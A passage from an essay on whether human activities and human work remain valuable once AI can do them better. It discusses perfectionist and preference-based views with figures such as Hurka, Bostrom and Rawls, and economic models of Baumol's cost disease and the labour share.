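Delegating a task rarely stops people from doing it themselves. Ana can still practise her scales however well the AI plays. But many demanding activities survive because other people pay for the results. Karlan gives the example of predicting how a protein folds. Universities paid molecular biologists to do this because the predictions were useful, and it took great skill until DeepMind's program AlphaFold learned to do it. People could still do it as a pastime, but Karlan doubts that science departments will keep supporting it. Mostly people who already have money and training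 will then tend to be able to keep up such pursuits.

AI systems have now proved enough in mathematics that a world where machines make all of the field's significant discoveries is less remote than when Karlan described such a world as science fiction. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports Gregory Conti's fear that AI will destroy the opportunities through which people develop their abilities and find a vocation. The essay replies that a solved problem can open up questions nobody could formulate before, and that AI may dull lazy people's minds but inspire ambitious people. This does little to reassure a perfectionist, who thinks that lazy people also benefit from developing their abilities.

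People may also get less practice in deciding what to aim for. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) argues that a system can be perfectly accurate about how to reach a goal without settling which goals are worth pursuing. A workplace still has to decide whether productivity means more output per worker, better service or less burnout. If AI systems routinely present such goals as already settled, people may stop asking what the goals should be. This is a conjecture rather than a measured effect, but it concerns what perfectionists care about most, because people use the ability to choose goals well in every other activity.

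### When a machine does it better

In 2016 Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, lost 4–1 to DeepMind's program AlphaGo. He retired three years later, explaining that even if he became number one, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated".

Karlan thinks Lee lost less than he supposed. If only five people in the universe played Go, and all of them played badly, being the best of them would be worth very little. The value lies mainly in how well someone plays, and AlphaGo did not make Lee play any worse. A fighter jet can outpace Usain Bolt without making his sprinting less of an achievement. Chess is more popular than ever, despite the strength of chess programs. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) adds that players train with these programs and use them to explore new lines of play.

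The paper also warns against defending human activity by listing what AI still can't do. Because that list keeps getting shorter, the paper compares this defense to the "god of the gaps", the habit of finding God in whatever science has not yet explained. Perfectionists can avoid this problem if they do not require human capacities to be unique. Karlan argues that discovering aliens who reason as we do would not make reasoning any less good for us, and that building a machine that reasons as we do should not either.

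*All Play and No Work?* (2025) argues that the mere existence of AI systems that do scientific research, philosophical research and art more efficiently than people would undermine the meaning and value of this work, even if people kept doing it. The paper argues that this is a reason to slow the development of AI.

The sprinter and the scientist have different aims. A sprinter wants to run fast himself, and a jet can't do that for him. A mathematician usually wants to find out something that nobody knows, and once a machine can settle the question in an afternoon, her proof no longer adds to what is known. She may still gain understanding, which may be good for her, but her work loses any worth that came from its contribution to knowledge.

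### Unnecessary obstacles

The philosopher Bernard Suits thought people in a world without needs would have plenty of worthwhile things to do, because they could play games. He defined a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Hurka illustrates the three elements of a game with golf. The player has a goal that can be described without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole. The rules forbid the most efficient means, such as carrying the ball there by hand. And the player accepts the rules because they make the game possible. A farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine also uses inefficient means, but he is not playing a game, since he would much rather have the machine.

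Automation can therefore turn work into something like a game even when the worker's movements stay the same. If the farmer is given a harvester but still cuts one field by scythe because he likes the challenge, he is playing a game in Suits's sense. Lederman, in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, prefers to call such activities artificial projects, because they include grim ones such as Scott's march to the South Pole.

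Suits thought games were the supreme good. Hurka makes the weaker claim that playing good games for their own sake is one good among several, for two reasons. First, good games are difficult in the way that complex achievements are. Second, someone who plays for the difficulty loves something good for the property that makes it good, and Hurka regards that love as a further good.

Tasioulas, in the other half of the paper, disputes that difficulty explains the value of games and argues that their main good is play, not achievement. *Games and the Good Life* raises objections to both accounts. The disagreement matters for AI systems that help people with their hobbies. If Tasioulas is right, an amateur quartet that never improves but enjoys its Thursday evenings may be getting nearly everything its hobby offers, and an assistant that kept suggesting harder pieces would have misunderstood the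 quartet.

### The value of being needed

Hurka concedes that games lack one important good. Winning at chess may be as hard as freeing a nation from oppression, but he thinks freeing a nation is a better thing to have done as well as a more useful one. Tiger Woods is admirable, but we should admire Nelson Mandela more. If people could produce food and cure diseases by pushing a button, they could still go through the motions of farming and medicine, but their activity would lack the value that comes from "actually feeding or curing people".

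Lederman also thinks that meeting other people's needs is good in itself, and that a world without needed work would have lost something, but he denies that it would be worse overall. He argues that it would be narcissistic to regret the end of disease because it took away your chance to be a hero. He compares the loss to the gradual disappearance of the dialects in Val Camonica, an Italian alpine valley whose villages have their own words for every stage of a chestnut's life. It makes sense to grieve for the dialects, but even the old people don't want to return to a time when they couldn't be sure of a meal.

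It is less clear what being needed requires. Hurka also describes the missing good as producing goods "that would not otherwise exist", which is a stricter condition. Suppose two equally good doctors are on a ward, and one treats a patient whom the other would have treated just as well. She has cured him, but he would have recovered without her. Few people would think that her colleague's presence made her work worthless, and it is hard to see why a machine that is only as good as she is would do so. If the machine would have cured him with less risk, however, she has made him worse off by treating him herself, and her work begins to look like a hobby.

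The stricter condition is easier to meet when someone wants a human to do the work. Ana wants a human teacher, so the man who teaches her produces something she values that no machine could provide. The perfectionist argument here depends on the preferences that the previous argument counted. As long as recipients want human work for its own sake, some human work is still needed, and the people who do it have the good that Hurka thinks a push-button farmer would lack.

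### Life in Deep Utopia

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagines that everything has gone well with AI. People live in a "post-instrumental" condition, in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. They can also reshape their own minds and bodies, so they could switch off boredom. The question is whether their lives would be good, not just whether they would feel good.

Astral Codex Ten's review of *Deep Utopia* presents Bostrom's answers as a series of concessions to people with increasingly strict ideas of what counts as cheating. Those who object only to artificial bliss can spend their time appreciating art and science. Those who want the possibility of failure can climb Everest. Technology could put them on the summit instantly, but people still climb it even though a helicopter can already take them there.

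People who want to make a difference to someone else are harder to satisfy, because a machine could do it better. Bostrom proposes artificial purpose, which people create so that they have something to do. Suppose Cleo pledges to be unhappy unless Ben climbs Everest, and has her brain altered so that she can't break the pledge. If Ben climbs it, he saves her from real unhappiness. Cleo also benefits from having helped a friend by giving him a purpose.

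The reviewer finds this gimmicky. Ben is needed once Cleo has made the pledge, but she created the need only so that he could meet it. Anyone who cared about her happiness would have advised her against it, and an AI that could release her from the pledge would do her more good than Ben could. Football supporters may be just as unhappy when their team loses, but they don't care about the result *in order to* give the players something to do. So it helps to ask whether people would still have the need if nobody lacked a purpose. Supporters would still want their team to win and Ana would still want a human teacher, but Cleo would have had no reason to make her pledge.

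Bostrom's discussion of social and cultural entanglement, the ways in which other people's wishes and traditions call for a particular person's effort, is more helpful. A grandmother may have wanted her own descendants to remember her. A robot can't fast on Yom Kippur on somebody's behalf, for the same reason that it can't apologise for him. These purposes can remain however capable machines become, but only if people continue to care about their grandmothers and their fasts in a world where they could easily change what they care about.

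Astral Codex Ten doubts that even these activities would survive complete knowledge. If scientists could calculate exactly how much each person will lift after a year of perfect training, weightlifting competitions would hold no surprises. If people knew which religion was true and how each act of worship worked, going to church might feel like filing taxes. The reviewer is more impressed by Bostrom's passing suggestion to set up zones where the technology doesn't work and a climber who falls really dies. Such zones would restore risk and difficulty, but they would restore the good of being needed only if people in them depended on one another.

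Raising children is the most uncomfortable case. Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive* summarises Bostrom's worry that if an AI nanny were better for a child in every way, parents who raised the child themselves would always be causing some harm. Lederman is not sure that Bostrom is right, because much of caring for someone consists of small things, and the value of doing them for each other might outweigh doing them a bit worse. One could add that a child may need to be loved by her parents in particular, which no nanny could do for them. But that is a stronger reason for parents to give their love and company than to change nappies themselves. And perfectionists can't settle the matter by appealing to the parents' own growth, since the child would be harmed for the sake of it.

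### Four cases

The preference-satisfaction view and perfectionism often lead to the same recommendation for different reasons. In the cases below, people could do something themselves or leave it to a machine. An activity is "excellent" if it develops and uses demanding human capacities.

| Case | Example | Preference-satisfaction view | Perfectionism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted and excellent | Ana loves working on a Bach suite | Protect it | Protect it |
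| Wanted but trivial | A retired librarian likes stamping return dates by hand | Protect it | Little reason to protect it |
| Excellent but unwanted | A gifted pupil has lost interest in the cello | No reason, unless she would want it later or on reflection | Keep the opportunity open and perhaps encourage her |
| Neither | A clerk hates retyping invoices that a machine can read | Automate it | Automate it |

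An AI that relied on perfectionism alone would treat the librarian wrongly, because it would make his claim to go on stamping books depend on how complex stamping is, which would be insulting. If he only wants to go on stamping books and harms nobody by it, he has a good claim to be left in peace.

A perfectionist has to be careful about what counts as trivial. Getting a ball into a hole is a trivial result, but golf is not trivial by Hurka's measure, which depends on the process. An activity scores lower if it has few steps, or many repetitive ones. Bradford's standard is broader, since anything difficult enough qualifies, and she counts subsistence farming and full-time parenting as lives of achievement.

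The gifted pupil is the only one of the four whose participation perfectionism protects but the preference-satisfaction view might not. The perfectionist has less reason to push her, though, if part of the good of a difficult activity lies in loving the difficulty, as Hurka thinks. A pupil who practises because her assistant has locked the television would then get only some of that good. In this she resembles the farmer who would rather have the harvester. An assistant could still tell her once that she might regret giving up, and make sure that she can start again at thirty.

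### Should an AI take sides about how to live?

Many liberals think that perfectionism is a poor basis for public decisions even if it is true. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argued that a just state may not subsidise opera or the theatre on the ground that they are intrinsically valuable, though people who value them can form associations to pay for them. Because citizens have very different ideas of a good life, Rawls thought they would not agree to a principle that let the state promote some people's ideals at others' expense.

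Jonathan Quong argues in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011) that such subsidies are usually paternalistic even though they coerce no one. The town could divide its music budget among the residents, who could then spend the money on cello lessons if they wanted to. By paying for lessons instead, the town implies that it doesn't trust them to choose well.

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz defended an openly perfectionist liberalism. He argued that autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue good things, and that it requires an adequate range of worthwhile options. He therefore thought governments should help provide such options, though they should generally use coercion only to prevent harm. His view would support keeping a cello teacher in town so that children could choose to take lessons, but not forcing any child to take them. Quong can reply that the town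 could support many different options, and that it already takes sides by choosing the cello over skateboarding.

Neutrality still permits some protection of human excellence. Rawls himself believed that people generally enjoy using their developed abilities, and enjoy it more as those abilities become more complex. If he was right, a neutral planner can make room for music because residents will probably enjoy it, without judging that it would be good for them even if they didn't.

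These arguments are about states, which tax people and can force them to obey. A system that plans services for a whole town is similar enough for the arguments to apply to it too. Ana's personal assistant is more like a friend, and a friend may tell her that she is wasting her talent. She could even ask the assistant to nag her. But a company that built the same ideal of a good life into millions of assistants would have more influence over how people live than most friends do, and its customers would have no vote on the ideal.

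### Who decides what is excellent?

Hurka avoids some familiar snobbery by measuring how complex, varied and precise an activity is, whatever its subject, so ice hockey can score as well as opera. But someone still has to choose those qualities as the ones to measure. A person who sits quietly with a dying friend may be doing something very good that involves hardly any means and ends. Hurka admits he is unsure why people admire the sheer strength of a boxer but not that of a champion pie-eater, and wonders whether boxing merely has the advantage of being old.

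An AI built around a measure like his could consistently do harm. It might steer people towards chess and away from gossip because chess has a structure it can score. The risk is smaller if the system uses perfectionism only to keep many kinds of demanding activity available. It would then have to judge roughly which activities are worth keeping, but it wouldn't have to rank them.

Karlan raises a different worry about elitism. Becoming excellent takes time, teachers and equipment, and in unequal societies these go mostly to people who are already well off. If they also have easier access to AI tutors and tools, two people who try equally hard may end up with very unequal achievements, like the brother and sister poets. A perfectionist who thinks that developing abilities is good for everyone should care more about who gets lessons than about whether the best cellists are human. This could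 again favour the AI tutor, since parents who could never afford a human teacher may be able to afford a subscription.

### Excellence and paid work

Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI. He had already spoken of the threats that AI poses to "human dignity, labor and justice" (quoted in Lederman's 2026 essay in Life & Letters). Catholic teaching on work has long had a perfectionist strand. In *Laborem Exercens* (1981), John Paul II wrote that work lets people fulfil themselves as human beings as well as transform nature to meet their needs. He called technology an ally, but thought it could become almost an enemy when it took away workers' satisfaction, creativity and responsibility.

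This tradition differs from Hurka's perfectionism over simple jobs. By Hurka's measure, sweeping a street is worth little because it involves few, similar steps. John Paul II held that work has value first because a person does it, and only then because of the kind of work it is. On his view, the sweeper's dignity doesn't depend on sweeping being difficult. This doesn't mean a town should keep employing him to sweep once a machine can do the job, since he could have the same dignity doing something else.

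By contrast, the philosopher John Danaher's *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* argues that work is bad and that we should welcome its automation. Lederman grew up revering hard work but still agrees with much of this. Lederman tells the story of Luo Huazhang, a former factory worker in Sichuan who couldn't find a job that left him time for himself. Luo quit, cycled to Tibet and back, and began reading philosophy. His post "Lying Flat is Justice" resonated with overworked young people across China in 2021.

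A perfectionist can easily approve of Luo's choice, since philosophy and a ride to Tibet probably demanded more of his abilities than the factory did. Marx, whom Hurka counts among the defenders of difficult activity for its own sake, expected people to keep working after scarcity ended, because they would want to. So perfectionism supports keeping people in jobs only where the jobs use their abilities well and nothing as good would replace them. The cello teacher's job may meet both conditions, but the invoice clerk's does not.

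Whether something as good will replace a lost job is partly a practical question. Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, examines the common reply that people can find the goods of work elsewhere, often in better activities. Luo found them in cycling, but he was 31 and had chosen to leave his job. A 58-year-old clerk who loses hers may have as much free time but no idea what to do with it. A perfectionist would therefore want her town to offer activities she could join, such as a choir that takes beginners.

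## Whether people will be able to afford human work

Ana can have a human teacher only while somebody pays him enough to go on teaching. As machines make most other things cheaper, his lessons will become more expensive by comparison. This is called the Baumol effect, after the economist William Baumol, who concluded that society as a whole could still afford human services. But whether a particular person could still afford a teacher may come to depend more on her wealth than on her earnings.

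### Why the quartet gets dearer

In 1965 Baumol and William Bowen wrote that a violinist's output per hour in a Schubert quartet "is relatively fixed" (quoted in Naked Keynesianism's *Baumol's cost disease and healthcare*, 2013). Playing the piece still takes four people as long as it did in Schubert's day, yet musicians now earn far more because they could do other work instead. Chicago Booth's *Diagnosing William Baumol's Cost Disease* explains that a quartet has to raise its cellist's pay or lose the cellist to a better-paid job.

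Suppose the people of a town either make chairs or play in quartets, and a concert takes ten hours of labour, including rehearsal. The chair workshop then doubles its output per hour, while a concert still takes ten hours. If chairs still sell for $20, the workshop can double its wages, and musicians must earn as much as chair makers or they will leave to make chairs.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
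| Chairs made per hour | 1 | 2 |
| Hours of labour per concert | 10 | 10 |
| Hourly wage in both jobs | $20 | $40 |
| Price of a chair | $20 | $20 |
| Price of a concert | $200 | $400 |
| Price of a concert in chairs | 10 | 20 |
| Price of a concert in hours of wages | 10 | 10 |

The price of a concert relative to a chair has doubled, but a concert still costs ten hours' wages, and the town can have more of both. If its residents work 1,000 hours in all, they might have started with 800 chairs and 20 concerts, and could now have 1,400 chairs and 30 concerts. Music's share of their spending would rise from 20% to 30% without anyone having to buy fewer chairs.

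Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* quotes an example from the economists Helland and Tabarrok. Performing Beethoven's String Quartet No. 14 takes 2.66 hours of labour, which cost $3.02 at the average wage of 1826 and $70.33 at the average wage of 2010. The performance became 23 times as expensive because people became much better at producing other things.

Baumol, writing in Policy Options, calculated that if American health care costs kept rising at their recent rate, they would grow from 15% of the average person's income in 2005 to 62% in 2105. He thought society could still afford them. If real incomes grew by 2% a year, for instance, the 38% left over in 2105 would be worth more than three times as much as the 85% left over in 2005. The economist Joan Robinson had pointed out to him that when productivity rises almost everywhere, goods and services take less human labour to produce, and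 that labour is what people really give up to get them.

Baumol's reassurance is weaker if the industries with rising productivity stop needing people. The cellist's pay rises because she could work at the chair workshop instead. If machines make the chairs without workers, she loses that better-paid alternative, and her pay depends on what listeners will pay for a concert.

Francois (2019), in *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth"*, describes a model of the period before that point. In the model, people do fewer and fewer kinds of work, but the relative price of the work they still do rises, which can keep their share of total income roughly stable. This can continue only while people do some things better than machines.

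### Growing richer and wanting different things

Rising productivity changes what people buy in two ways. The price effect comes from the change in relative prices. If concerts become twice as expensive relative to chairs and people attend only slightly fewer, concerts take a larger share of spending. The income effect comes from people being richer, and would occur even if relative prices stayed the same. A household might spend 5% of a $40,000 income on live music, but 10% of an $80,000 income. Economists call such a good a luxury, which means only that richer people spend a larger share of their budget on it.

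The two effects can work against each other in Ana's case. In the earlier example, a human teacher was worth an extra $30 a lesson to her, and she did better with him than with the AI tutor if he charged less than $25. Suppose that wages double and his fee rises from $20 to $40, while the AI lesson and the value of what she learns stay the same. She will now do better with him only if the extra value she places on a human teacher has grown by more than half, to over $45. Being richer may well have that effect.

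Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2015), in *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, estimated how much income and price effects each contributed to the shift from farming to manufacturing and then to services. They used household surveys from the United States and India, and postwar data for 39 countries. In one version of the paper, they attribute over 75% of this shift to income effects.

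The share attributed to income depends on the model. In their June 2020 draft, Comin and colleagues attribute to income effects over 73% of the movement of employment within countries that their model predicts. They also note that the economist Timo Boppart found roughly equal contributions from income and prices. Many earlier models assumed that income effects fade as countries get rich, but theirs allows the effects to persist, which the data seem to support.

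Imas uses this result to predict that once AI makes most goods cheap, much spending will move to a "relational sector" of goods and services whose value to the customer depends partly on a person's involvement. Cheap machine-made goods raise real incomes, and if richer people want more from the relational sector, it will grow even if automation proceeds equally fast in every sector. The Baumol effect would then add to its share of spending. Imas regards the high price of human services as good in this respect because it keeps people employed.

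Imas's evidence comes partly from how rich people spend now. In 2022, the highest-earning fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much in total as the lowest-earning fifth, but the ratio was much larger for categories such as restaurant meals, entertainment and education. He adds that the relational parts of the economy already employ nearly 50 million Americans.

These figures don't show how much of that spending is specifically for having a human do the work. Rich parents may pay for a private school because it has small classes and good exam results, and restaurants employ cooks partly because robots still cook badly. Comin and colleagues' category, services, is even broader and includes banking and telecommunications. Their work supports the claim that people want different things as they get richer, but Imas's argument also depends on people wanting humans to provide those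 things even when machines could.

### How human work could take nearly all spending

In his March 2026 essay for Forethought, Trammell shows that even a mild liking for human work could keep most income flowing to workers. He imagines that people's wellbeing, or utility, depends on the amount of machine-made goods, *K*, and the amount of human work, *L*, that each of them consumes:

*u*(*K*, *L*) = 10(1 − *e*^−*K*) + (1 − *e*^−*L*)

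People can get at most 10 units of utility from machine-made goods and at most 1 from human work, however much they consume, so nobody needs human work to live well.

The labour share is the part of all income that pays for human work. It has historically been about 60%. In this model, we can work it out from what people would pay for one more unit of each good. Prices have to be proportional to the utility of one more unit, since otherwise people could gain by buying less of one good and more of the other. One more unit of machine-made goods adds about 10*e*^−*K*, and one more unit of human work adds about *e*^−*L*. Multiplying each by its quantity gives the relative amounts that people spend:

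labour share = *Le*^−*L* / (*Le*^−*L* + 10*Ke*^−*K*)

Machines can multiply, but there is never more than one worker per person, so *L* stays at 1.

| Machine-made goods per person (*K*) | Value of one more machine-made unit | Value of one more unit of human work | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.68 | 0.37 | 9% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 20% |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.37 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 0.37 | 99% |

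When *K* rises from 5 to 10, the quantity of machine-made goods doubles, but the value of one more unit falls by a factor of almost 150. People have so much of everything machines make that they will pay almost nothing for more, so they spend nearly all their money on each other's work.

The labour share is 100% when there are no machine-made goods, falls to 9% at *K* = 1, and then rises. In an economy that followed this path, wages could therefore shrink as a share of income for a long time, and people could still end up spending almost all their income on human work.

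At *K* = 10, people spend 99% of their money on human work but get only about 6% of their utility from it, so their spending does not show that human work has become the most important thing in their lives. Prices reflect the value of one more unit, and a person with plenty of food and medicine will pay little for more of either, even though she would be much worse off without them.

Human work is also a luxury in this model. Trammell calculates that, at the prices that prevail when *K* is 5 and *L* is 1, people with less than 38% of the average budget would buy no human work, while someone immensely rich would spend about five-sixths of her money on it.

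### Why the share might fall anyway

Trammell doesn't expect the economy to follow this path. He thinks a preference for human work will slow the fall in the labour share but probably not stop it, mainly because machines will also provide things nobody has thought of yet.

He imagines an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 who notices that people have only so much use for horses, cheese and yurts, while a song takes as much labour as ever. Using the same formula, the economist could have predicted that people would eventually spend nearly all their income on singers. A thousand years later, they still spend almost nothing on singers. They have new goods instead, such as cars and smartphones, which most people would prefer to doubling their stock of horses yet again.

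To allow for such inventions, Trammell replaces the fixed limit of 10 with a number *N* that rises as new goods appear:

*u* = *N*(1 − *e*^−*K*/*N*) + (1 − *e*^−*L*)

If *N* grows in step with *K*, people never tire of what machines make. If *N* equals *K* and *L* stays at 1, the labour share is 1/(1 + *K*). That is 9% at *K* = 10, compared with 99% in the previous case, and 1% at *K* = 100. So the model's forecast depends almost entirely on whether invention raises *N* as fast as *K* grows.

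Singers are a rather convenient example for Trammell's argument. Teachers and nurses earn a much larger share of national income than singers do, and new inventions haven't made them marginal. But until recently people had no alternative to hiring them, so we can't infer from the history of these jobs whether patients will still pay for a nurse when a machine nurses just as well. Trammell accepts that some human identities may be hard to compete with, since people spend more to watch humans play chess than to watch chess programs.

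Trammell's second reason is that human services take up the customer's time. In another version of his model, *L* is the fraction of her time that a person spends on a human-provided good, and *N* is the quality of what machines offer:

*u* = (1 − *L*)*N*(1 − *e*^−*K*) + *L*

She gets 1 unit of utility if she spends all her time on the human good and *N*(1 − *e*^−*K*) if she spends none. Once the second amount exceeds 1, she does best to spend no time on the human good, even if it is free. For instance, Ana's lesson with her teacher is worth $80 to her before his fee. If a machine offered her another way to spend the hour, worth $100 to her after its cost, she would turn down the lesson even if he taught for free, although she would still prefer him to a machine teacher.

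This argument is weaker for services that save time or that have to take place anyway. A babysitter gives parents a free evening. A funeral takes about as long whether a person or a machine conducts it, so choosing a priest does not leave mourners with less time for entertainment.

Other things may also stay scarce and compete with human work for people's money. There are only so many natural beaches and historical artefacts. Spending on armies and lawyers can grow without limit because each side wants to have more than the other. Mining already makes up 1.2% of American GDP, while wages in arts, entertainment and recreation come to less than 0.6%.

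Finally, some rich people would rather own more than consume more. In *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Trammell told Patel that people who never tire of accumulating capital will save more than those who do, and may end up with most of the wealth. What the economy produces would then depend largely on what they want, and they may want few services from other people, such as cello lessons. Imas replied that wealthy people have usually accumulated wealth to win admiration, and then spent their fortunes on things such as libraries.

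### The record since the 1950s

*The Race Between Preferences and Technology* (Hubmer, 2023) found that richer households in the United States spend a larger share of their money on labour-intensive goods and services, so economic growth has tended to raise labour's share of income. But it also found that cheaper equipment has pushed that share down, because firms replace enough labour with it.

In an earlier version of the paper, Hubmer finds that the two forces roughly cancelled out until the early 1980s, when the price of equipment began to fall faster and the labour share started to decline.

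Trammell sees this as evidence that new uses for machines can outweigh people's growing taste for labour-intensive goods. Imas points out that the taste persisted while the labour share fell. Both readings fit the data, but we can learn little from either about the wish for a human provider, because Hubmer counts all the labour that goes into a product, including the work of people in factories and offices whom the customer never thinks about.

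Imas also says that Trammell is answering a different question. Imas accepts that the overall labour share may shrink, and claims only that spending and jobs will move towards relational work, which will remain a substantial part of the economy. He thinks the decline of artisans after industrialisation doesn't count against this, because most households were too poor to pay extra for a handmade shirt once a factory could make one for much less. When shirts cost next to nothing, people may start to care again about who made them. He adds that billionaires, who can buy whatever they like, still buy handmade clothes and art by particular artists.

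Trammell replied in the comments on Imas's essay that billionaires' spending shows only what people would buy if they became much richer and nothing new were invented. Someone studying a person in medieval England with forty times the average income could not have predicted how much an American earning $40,000 today spends on services performed by people. This seems right about the distant future, but most of today's goods will still be on sale in ten years, so the spending of the rich may be a reasonable guide over that period.

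### A small share of a large income

Trammell and Patel predicted in an essay that capital would eventually receive almost all income. In his response, *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) argues that a labour share of zero is an extreme case that requires very particular conditions. It could happen if machines became perfect substitutes for people in every task, or if the stock of capital grew without limit.

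Capital grows without limit only if each new machine always earns enough to make saving worthwhile. Albrecht suggests that AI equipment might lose 30% of its value each year, mostly because better models make it obsolete, and that savers might want a further 3% for waiting. New machines would then have to earn more than 33% a year forever, no matter how many already existed. If returns fell below that, capital would stop accumulating, perhaps when its owners were receiving 70% or 80% of income.

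Albrecht's basic model assumes that giving up one unit of consumption always yields one unit of capital. Trammell rejects this assumption in the March essay, because machines that build machines could become extremely cheap compared with concerts. He also allows that labour's share of income might settle at a low level, such as 5%, instead of zero. For someone who lives on wages, the difference between 5% and 30% matters more than whether the share reaches zero.

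Forecasts of the labour share depend on what the forecaster assumes about new jobs. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), the share settles at about 40% if automation creates no new work for people, and at about 60% if new work fully offsets automation.

People can still do a great deal of work when the labour share is low. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of income and pays 60 of them in wages. If it grows to 2,000 units and the labour share falls to 5%, workers receive 100 units, two-thirds more than before, and everyone could still have a job. The labour share measures only money, so it doesn't show how many jobs there are or how many hours people work, and it leaves out people who play the cello or look after their parents without pay.

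According to *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI can raise wages while lowering the labour share if it substitutes for human labour easily, but not too easily. In Restrepo's model in *We Won't be Missed* (2025), AI can do all economically valuable work and the labour share falls towards zero, yet total wages are higher than before. This is because people could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they produce now. If workers were more productive in that zone than in the AI economy, an efficient market would already have moved them there.

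Restrepo's result is about total wages, so some workers' wages could still fall. It also doesn't hold if people and AI compete for a scarce resource that both need. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) are less hopeful and think wages may fall below what a person needs to survive.

Restrepo also doubts that people will insist on a human therapist when an AI knows them perfectly and never gets tired. He still expects people to keep some jobs in fields such as hospitality, crafts and care, because the computing power needed to replace them would be more valuable in other uses.

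### Who would get the teachers?

Suppose a town has a hundred adults, and ten of them own all the machines. Every adult earns $10,000 a year by providing services to other people, for a total of $1 million. The machines bring in another $9 million, so each owner receives an extra $900,000. Everyone spends 10% of their income on these services.

Each owner then spends $91,000 and employs about nine people full time. The ten owners together get 91 of the 100 years of work the town can provide each year. The other ninety adults share the remaining nine. If everyone owned an equal part of the machines, each adult would get one year of someone else's work. The labour share is 10% in both cases.

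The split could be even more unequal. The ninety adults without machines have only a tenth of the average income. If they were like the consumers in Trammell's example, they would spend nothing on human work, because those consumers treat it as a luxury and buy it only once their budget reaches 38% of the average.

*Revisiting Baumol's Disease* similarly argues that in existing economies, Baumol's claim that society can afford its services holds only on average, and people whose incomes don't keep up may lose access to them. Someone who lives on wages has to work at least an hour to pay for an hour with a teacher who earns the same as she does, no matter how cheap manufactured goods become. To buy more hours than she works, she would need another source of income.

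There are several ways to provide that income. *Revisiting Baumol's Disease* recommends that governments fund services such as health care for everyone through progressive taxes or social insurance. For cultural activities, which the state can't always supply, it recommends redistributing income and wealth so that people can pay for these activities themselves. Restrepo suggests paying everyone a dividend from the income that computing power generates, or treating computing power as a partly public resource, like land.

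Imas told Patel that he worries about making people dependent on a government payment, because whoever is in power could stop it. He thinks shares in capital would be more secure, since people would own them, though it is hard to know which companies' shares to give out.

Taxing capital to pay for all this might backfire. Albrecht argues that people would save less, which would mean fewer machines and lower wages, so a tax meant to help Ana pay her teacher could reduce what she earns. His argument applies while workers still depend on machines to be productive, and he notes that governments could tax consumption or land instead. Francois thinks that once machines do all the inventing, sharing out their ownership would no longer slow growth, because people would not need rewards to innovate. He still expects the owners to resist it.

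Barnett and colleagues, whose company wants to bring about full automation as soon as possible, are more optimistic. They expect that even small investments will be enough to live on in a much richer world, and that welfare states will support people who have none. They cite the rise in public social spending in developed countries over the past century, from less than 10% of GDP to between 15% and 35%. But governments depended on citizens' work and the taxes on it when they expanded these programmes, so the trend may not continue once that dependence ends.

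### When a market would keep the teacher

The market will keep Ana's teacher in work without any help if enough pupils want a human teacher, can tell that he is human, and can afford a fee that makes teaching worth his while. An AI assistant then only has to find him when someone asks. If pupils want him but are too poor to pay, the obvious remedy is to give them more money, which they are also free to spend on something else. People who want human teachers and can afford them may still lose them all, because each pupil decides separately.

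If people could easily afford a human teacher and still choose the machine, they probably want a human teacher less than they want other things. That removes most of the preference-based case for keeping him, but not the perfectionist one.

An economist can tell the town that keeping a teacher will mean giving up twenty chairs a year instead of ten. But no forecast can settle whether the teacher is worth twenty chairs, because that depends on what people value and what is good for them. If human work becomes cheaper, the case against honouring people's wish for it weakens, but the reasons for honouring it stay the same.

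It also matters why human work is cheap. The Week's *How a productivity phenomenon explains the unraveling of America* recalls that Agatha Christie had never expected to be rich enough to own a car or too poor to employ servants. Both happened because industry made cars cheap and gave people who might have become servants better jobs. If machines took over those jobs, and most people had nothing but their labour to sell, anyone who owned enough machines could afford servants again. Wealthy people could easily get human service, because the people serving them would have no alternative. A low fee would be much less troubling if it went to a teacher who also had income from capital and taught because he liked it.

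## When separate purchases cannot keep a human practice going

The residents of a town can each have good reasons to choose a machine over a person and still regret the combined result. A human practice may get too few buyers or trainees to continue. Employers who would like to keep their staff may face competitors who replace theirs. And buyers may stop paying extra for human work if they can't tell it from a machine's.

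### Too few pupils

Suppose Ana's teacher charges $20 a lesson, has 20 weekly pupils and needs 15 of them to make a living. Each pupil is $5 a lesson better off with him than with the AI tutor, as Ana was at that price. The AI tutor then gets better at teaching pop songs, which makes six of the pupils $2 a lesson better off with it than with him, so they switch. He has 14 pupils left and retires. Together, the six gain $12 a week and the 14 lose $70.

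The teacher could have prevented this by raising his fee to $21.43, which 14 pupils would still have been glad to pay. Needing a minimum number of buyers is therefore not enough to end a practice that its remaining customers value highly. The practice is at greater risk when customers act on guesses about what the others will do. A pupil who expects the teacher to retire may leave early to avoid changing teachers just before an exam, and if enough pupils leave for this reason, he will retire. The pupils could solve this problem by each promising to stay for a year if enough others promise too.

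Nobody can arrange such a promise with future pupils. A cellist may practise for fifteen years before she can teach well, and she has to guess at the start whether anyone will pay her to teach by then. If talented children give up because they expect no demand, a later generation that wants human teachers won't find any. An AI tutor could train new ones, but that would take years.

### A theatre $2,000 short

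Raising prices doesn't help if the people who benefit are not customers. Suppose a town theatre falls $2,000 a year short. Most of the town's 1,000 residents spend their evenings watching films that an AI makes to their taste, but every resident would pay $3 a year to keep the theatre open, perhaps because they might want to go one day. Together, they value keeping it open at $3,000 a year, which is more than the $2,000 it needs.

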